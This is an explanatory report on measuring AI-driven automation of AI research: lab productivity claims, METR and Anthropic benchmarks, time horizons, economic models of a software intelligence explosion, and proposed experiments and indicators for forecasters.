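OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

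Most of OpenAI's supporting figures measure effort. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day, measured at the price an outside customer would pay rather than at OpenAI's own cost. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing about $150 a day in June and then a steep rise from late July, which he guesses began when staff gained access to a new model. Such heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents helpful, but an agent can also use a lot of computing on an idea that fails.

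The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring output, and it reached a record in August. But researchers also had more computing power by then, so AI agents may not have caused the increase. Help Net Security reports that agents seldom did high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

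### Tests of research skill

Tests with a fixed task allow a fairer comparison between models. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was and does not carry over to real training.

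METR ran a harder version of this test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made the program 33 times as fast in 82 steps. Each further 1 percent speedup had taken roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4 percent. The models made only small contributions. METR considers the estimate of human costs very uncertain.

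The two results are compatible if AI is best at finding easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The robot can quickly clear the low branches of a neglected tree, but it adds little if people have already picked those branches. Many engineers at leading companies have worked on the companies' training programs for years, so the contest is probably the better guide to what agents add there.

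Anthropic has also tested agents on less tightly defined work. The agents looked for ways a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap between the two models they closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

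Choosing what to try next is the part of research where people keep the clearest advantage. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models to suggest a next step, showing them only the work up to that point. A Claude judge that knew how the work had ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. The models are improving, but these results do not show that they have better judgement than the researchers.

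### From faster researchers to faster progress

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, employees estimated how their output with Mythos Preview compared with their output without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR's first trial showed how far developers can overestimate such gains.

Even a true fourfold gain in productivity would not make AI progress four times as fast, since research also needs computing power. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take a roughly fortyfold gain, about ten times what it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough. It also interprets a timelines model from the AI Futures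 Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eightfold.

These estimates differ in the weight, w, on researchers' work relative to other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution σ between that work and other inputs is 1, speeding up the work by a factor m multiplies progress by m^w.

| Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress | Implied weight on researchers' work | Progress if researchers are 4 times as fast |
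|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 0.43 | 1.8 times |

Whitfill and Wu's data from outside the companies could not settle whether σ is below 1, which would make computing power a bottleneck.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is an outside measure of how much AI can do alone. METR tests AI systems on a set of mostly software tasks and pays programmers to do the same tasks to learn how long each takes a person. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took programmers about eight hours. A model's horizon is the task length, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. It was about two seconds for GPT-2 and three hours for GPT-5, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

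Anthropic says the horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the horizon's growth became 40 percent faster in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Growth in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, sped up by 90 percent in April 2024.

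Faster progress is not by itself evidence that AI is improving AI. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks only about four minutes long, so it could have done little research. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers.

METR could report only a minimum time horizon for Mythos Preview because the model had reached the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Such tasks are expensive to make and quickly become too easy. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to 160, about a month of work, in just over a year. Paying three programmers $150 an hour to complete each of ten month-long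 tasks would cost $720,000.

A longer horizon also does not translate directly into faster research. A model that succeeds half the time may need a person to check everything it does, and researchers have to choose their own problems. Tadepalli uses the trend to estimate how fast the share of research tasks AI can do is rising, but this requires assumptions about how long those tasks take.

### Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

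Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine measures like these to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. In simplified notation, acceleration sustains itself if:

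r · e · k > 1

Here r is the returns to research, e is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on Epoch AI's index, and k links algorithmic efficiency to that index. The estimate for r is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The estimate for k is 6.5, based on the relation between training computing power and index scores, so a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15 percent, that gain adds 1 percent to research effort, which in time makes algorithms another 1 percent more efficient. Above 15 percent, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

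Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for e. For a rough estimate, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimate, productivity has risen by about 9 percent per point. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

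The table shows how the comparison changes with other assumptions. The first row is their calculation, and each other row changes one part of it.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain observed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff work has a weight of one-third in research effort | 15% | 3% |
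| Productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4 | 15% | 17% over the last 4 points |

The second row uses Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training, and it reverses the conclusion. The last row also reverses it, because the condition depends on what the next point adds, while the 9 percent is an average over 16 points. The third and fourth rows make plausible changes that strengthen the conclusion. The calculation also combines employees' answers about Mythos Preview with a different model's score. For these reasons, it can't reliably show which side of the threshold the companies are on.

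In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. To estimate the links better, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share nobody can tell whether it is now large.

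The condition needs five more elasticities to account for the extra chips and data that would be bought with higher economic output or an AI company's higher revenue. Three measure how strongly AI capability responds to training computing power and to data, and how strongly economic output responds to AI capability. The other two measure how strongly algorithmic progress responds to computing power for experiments and for running AI systems as researchers.

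Research at AI companies could also speed up dramatically with little effect on GDP growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. They think an acceleration limited to the narrow abilities is more likely in the near term. Making training programs faster suits AI well because companies can quickly check the results. Testing a new way to run a hospital takes far longer, and the necessary data may be scarce.

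## Which measurements would move the forecasts

A measurement can change a forecast only if different results would lead to different predictions. Tadepalli identifies which quantities could change forecasts about AI research by modeling AI that improves itself and calculating how much of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion comes from each input.

### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

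In the usual idea production function, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from a unit of computing power on those tasks, so getting better at a task it can already do counts as efficiency. He holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips that run AI researchers fixed.

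An explosion requires fast progress in both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do hold research back. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with the same chips, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as ratios, which both have to exceed 1:

r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = k·s·g_h / ((1−σ)·g_R)

The efficiency ratio, r_E, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability ratio, r_C, is the number of times the ceiling that human tasks place on research doubles for the same increase in effort. The table explains the inputs. Growth rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 0.92 means efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year.

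| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty removed by learning this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| g_R, growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| k, how quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| σ, substitution between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| s, share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
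| g_h, growth of METR's time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

With the central values, r_E is 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and r_C is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli then runs 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent only efficiency falls short, in 7 percent only capability does, and in the remaining 7 percent both do. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

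### What knowing the rate of efficiency progress would settle

An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in the outcome on average, compared with 24 percent for learning all five other inputs together. A forecaster who starts out giving an explosion a 49 percent chance would, after learning the rate, be on average about as uncertain as someone who is 84 percent sure of the outcome.

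The simulations may understate the value of a good measurement. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, one of which is only 0.09 a year. He averages them before adding uncertainty, so this low estimate lies far outside the range he uses. If the low estimate is right, r_E is about 0.1 and an explosion cannot happen in the model, however capable AI becomes.

The estimate of 3.45 for the capability ratio, r_C, is also less certain than it looks. The value of k comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none of the measured tasks took more than 18.5 hours. At that value of k, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 percent of the research work still left to people. If the estimate includes all tasks longer than an hour, k falls to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. If σ is also zero, r_C falls to about 0.5.

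The most important omission from Tadepalli's model is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. The model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of experiments or slow experiments can't stop an explosion in it. Counting computing power for experiments as a research input would raise g_R to about 1.15 and lower r_E to 0.8, but it still wouldn't capture a hard limit on experiments. If such a limit exists, better data on efficiency would settle less than 45 percent of the real question. The model also leaves out full automation of research, and it treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only an efficiency gain.

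Settling whether a software explosion would occur might barely change a typical economist's growth forecast, because the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

### How evidence brings forecasters together, or fails to

Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether a bottleneck will limit AI's effect on growth. The first puts the probability at 20 percent and the second at 80 percent. Both expect growth of 3 percent a year if the bottleneck limits AI's effect and 10 percent if it doesn't. A study then produces a result that both consider five times as likely if the bottleneck hypothesis is true as if it is false, so each multiplies their odds by five. The first forecaster's odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, which is a probability of 56 percent.

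| Evidence | First forecaster's probability | First forecaster's growth forecast | Second forecaster's probability | Second forecaster's growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8.6% | 80% | 4.4% |
| One result | 56% | 6.1% | 95% | 3.3% |
| Two results | 86% | 4.0% | 99% | 3.1% |

The gap between their growth forecasts falls from 4.2 points to 2.8 after the first result and to 0.9 after the second. The second result narrows the gap this much only if it is independent of the first, because two studies that share a flawed dataset provide little more evidence than one. If the first result instead went against the hypothesis with equal strength, their probabilities would also move closer together, to 5 and 44 percent.

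The forecasters converge because they agree on what the result means. They could disagree about what Whitfill and Wu's estimates mean, because two versions of the same analysis gave opposite answers on whether computing power can replace researchers. Suppose each forecaster trusts the version that fits their own view, and considers its result five times as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong. The first then moves from 20 to 5 percent and the second from 80 to 95. The gap between their probabilities grows from 60 to 90 points, although neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

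More data of the same kind could make both estimates more precise without bringing them closer together. The forecasters need a test for which the two hypotheses predict different results, and need to write down beforehand how likely each result is under each hypothesis.

### Six measurements worth making

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers have already learned much of what they can from existing data using theory and statistics. Experiments let researchers change one thing at a time and test the assumptions behind the models. The table lists proposals for AI research and the wider economy, with rough estimates of how soon each could produce results.

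| Measurement | What it would inform | Who could collect it | First results | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized limits on researchers' computing power | σ between computing power and researchers | AI companies; universities on a small scale | 6–12 months | Teams share chips; results don't carry over to large models |
| Repeated efficiency tests on leading models | Growth of efficiency; returns to research, r | AI companies and outside evaluators | About a year | Tests leak or become too easy |
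| Audited logs of research time | Share of research tasks automated | AI companies, with outside auditors | 3–6 months | Software can't see people think; company priorities change |
| Price index per completed task | Real output of AI services | Statistical agencies | 1–2 years | Quality and the mix of tasks change |
| Linked records of firms' AI use and output | Cost savings, delays and σ in production | Statistical agencies | 2–4 years | Better-run firms adopt first |
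| Long-run forecasts tied to short-run indicators | Which evidence would change each forecast | Survey organisations | Months for forecasts, 1–3 years for outcomes | Indicators have little bearing on 2050 |

#### Randomized limits on computing power

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve AI software. The budgets would have to differ greatly. If computing power contributes two-thirds of research effort, the constant-elasticity formula gives the following results for a team with a reduced budget.

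| Share of computing power left | Effort left if σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 60% | 63% | 65% |
| One-tenth | 14% | 22% | 30% |

A trial that halved budgets could hardly distinguish these values of σ, because research output varies so much between teams. Cutting budgets by nine-tenths would separate them more clearly, but few companies would do that to a good team. They could instead give some teams ten times as much AI labour with the same computing power for experiments, which would multiply research effort by 1.4, 2.2 or 3.0, depending on σ.

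The potential for a software explosion depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress at most about 30-fold if σ is about 0.83, and about 2-fold if σ is 0.5.

Universities could run such trials sooner than companies, but only with small models. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. A small trial could therefore suggest that researchers need few chips even if research on leading models needs many. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. The full test requires a training run as large as those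 for the latest models, which only a few companies can afford.

#### Repeated efficiency tests

Evaluators could measure the quantity that matters most in Tadepalli's model by choosing a fixed set of research tasks and a pass mark, then finding the least computing power each new model needs to reach that mark. They would have to keep the tasks secret and include some that current models fail. Even a rough result could be decisive because, with research staff growing at the central rate, r_E would be about 0.5 if efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year and 1.9 if it improved fivefold.

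A similar series already exists for training. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and gains at that scale may differ from gains in the largest models.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators, including a yearly measure of efficiency. The paper points out that this measure doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of better data or larger training runs. Companies could separate them by training some models with new algorithms on old data and others with old algorithms on new data. They would also have to report how much staff and computing power grew over the same months. Tadepalli's figures for efficiency and staff come from different periods, which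 makes their ratio less reliable.

#### Audited logs of research time

Another of the 14 indicators comes from software that sorts what appears on a researcher's screen into activities, such as writing code, planning experiments or checking AI's work. If AI is taking over research, researchers should spend more of their time directing and checking AI. Auditors could compare a random sample of the software's logs with the projects they describe.

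Hours don't measure output, because a researcher who spends most of the week checking AI's work may be achieving much more than before, or may be correcting mistakes she wouldn't have made herself. The logs would still show more clearly than METR's tests which tasks remain for people. Anthropic already weights its automation index by staff time, but it hasn't published the list of tasks or their individual ratings. If it did, outsiders could estimate the automated share directly.

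#### Prices, firms and forecasts

To build a price index for AI, a statistical agency could buy the same jobs every quarter, such as summarising a contract or fixing a software fault, from the cheapest service that meets a set standard. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing which service had produced them. In the earlier example of household spending on AI, the choice of index changed AI's contribution to GDP growth from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. A better index would therefore mostly change what forecasters count as growth today, and would do less to help them predict how production will change by 2050.

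Linked company records could detect moderate effects much sooner than national accounts can. Suppose productivity growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms. Comparing 10,000 firms that use AI with 10,000 that don't would then give a standard error of 0.28 points, so one year of data would be enough to detect a one-point difference. But well-run firms may both adopt AI earlier and grow faster for other reasons. A government could separate these effects by offering AI tools and training to randomly chosen firms. Some firms may still gain by taking customers from others, so comparing whole industries or regions would help show how much of the gain adds to national output.

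The records should also show how firms divide their spending between AI, other equipment and staff. If bottlenecks were weak, the share spent on staff would shrink. This evidence is the most likely to change the minds of economists who accept that AI will be capable but still forecast 3.5 percent growth.

Survey organisations can find out in advance how much a result would matter by asking respondents for two forecasts of growth in the late 2040s. One would assume that an indicator, such as the share of working hours that involve AI, passes a certain level by 2029, and the other that it doesn't. For example, an economist might give a 25 percent chance that it passes, and forecast growth of 3.4 percent if it does and 2.2 percent if it doesn't. Her weighted average is 2.5 percent, and the 1.2-point difference shows how much her forecast depends on the indicator. If most respondents give nearly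 the same forecast either way, the indicator isn't worth collecting for this purpose.

### Secrecy, gaming and changes during a study

Figures on how a company divides its computing power would reveal its strategy to competitors. Chan and colleagues report that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pretraining. They suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, possibly with only industry totals published. Totals offer limited protection with so few leading firms. If there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

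Companies also have reasons to shape the figures. Reporting rapid automation may impress investors, and reporting slow automation may keep regulators away. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–24 pace, into one. A developer close to such a threshold has a reason to prefer a measure that shows slower progress. Outside auditors could choose the samples themselves and compare time logs, spending records and efficiency tests, because manipulating them all consistently is harder.

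The way AI research is done can also change during a study. Willison describes a steep rise in spending on AI agents, so a six-month trial at OpenAI ending in August 2026 would have averaged results from two very different ways of working. Reassigning teams every few weeks and reporting results separately for each model would help, but each comparison would have less data.

Even accurate indicators can give late warning. Most of those that Chan and colleagues propose record automation that has already happened, and small changes matter more as automation nears completion. In Tadepalli's model, raising the automated share of research tasks from 40 to 45 percent raises the ceiling on research output by about a quarter, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent multiplies the ceiling by almost six. An indicator that rises by five points in both cases would give little sign that the second change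 has a much larger effect.

### Disagreement that measurement cannot remove

Some of the quantities that will determine growth in 2050 don't exist yet, such as σ in an economy where machines do almost everything. Returns to research may change too. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a self-sustaining acceleration can still end if data, chips or human judgement become bottlenecks.

Growth also depends on decisions that governments and voters have not yet made, such as how many immigrants to admit or whether to let AI practise medicine. Better data may influence those decisions, but they can't be measured in advance. Forecasters may also expect the same free services and medical advances but predict different GDP growth because they disagree about how statisticians will value them.

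A late acceleration is especially hard to rule out. If the growth rate rose by the same proportion each year from 2.5 percent in 2026 to 10 percent in 2050, it would be only about 3.1 percent in 2030. By then, national accounts could not reliably distinguish that path from steady 2.5 percent growth. Forecasters might detect the difference earlier from measurements of AI research and individual firms, but only if they already agree on how those measurements relate to growth.
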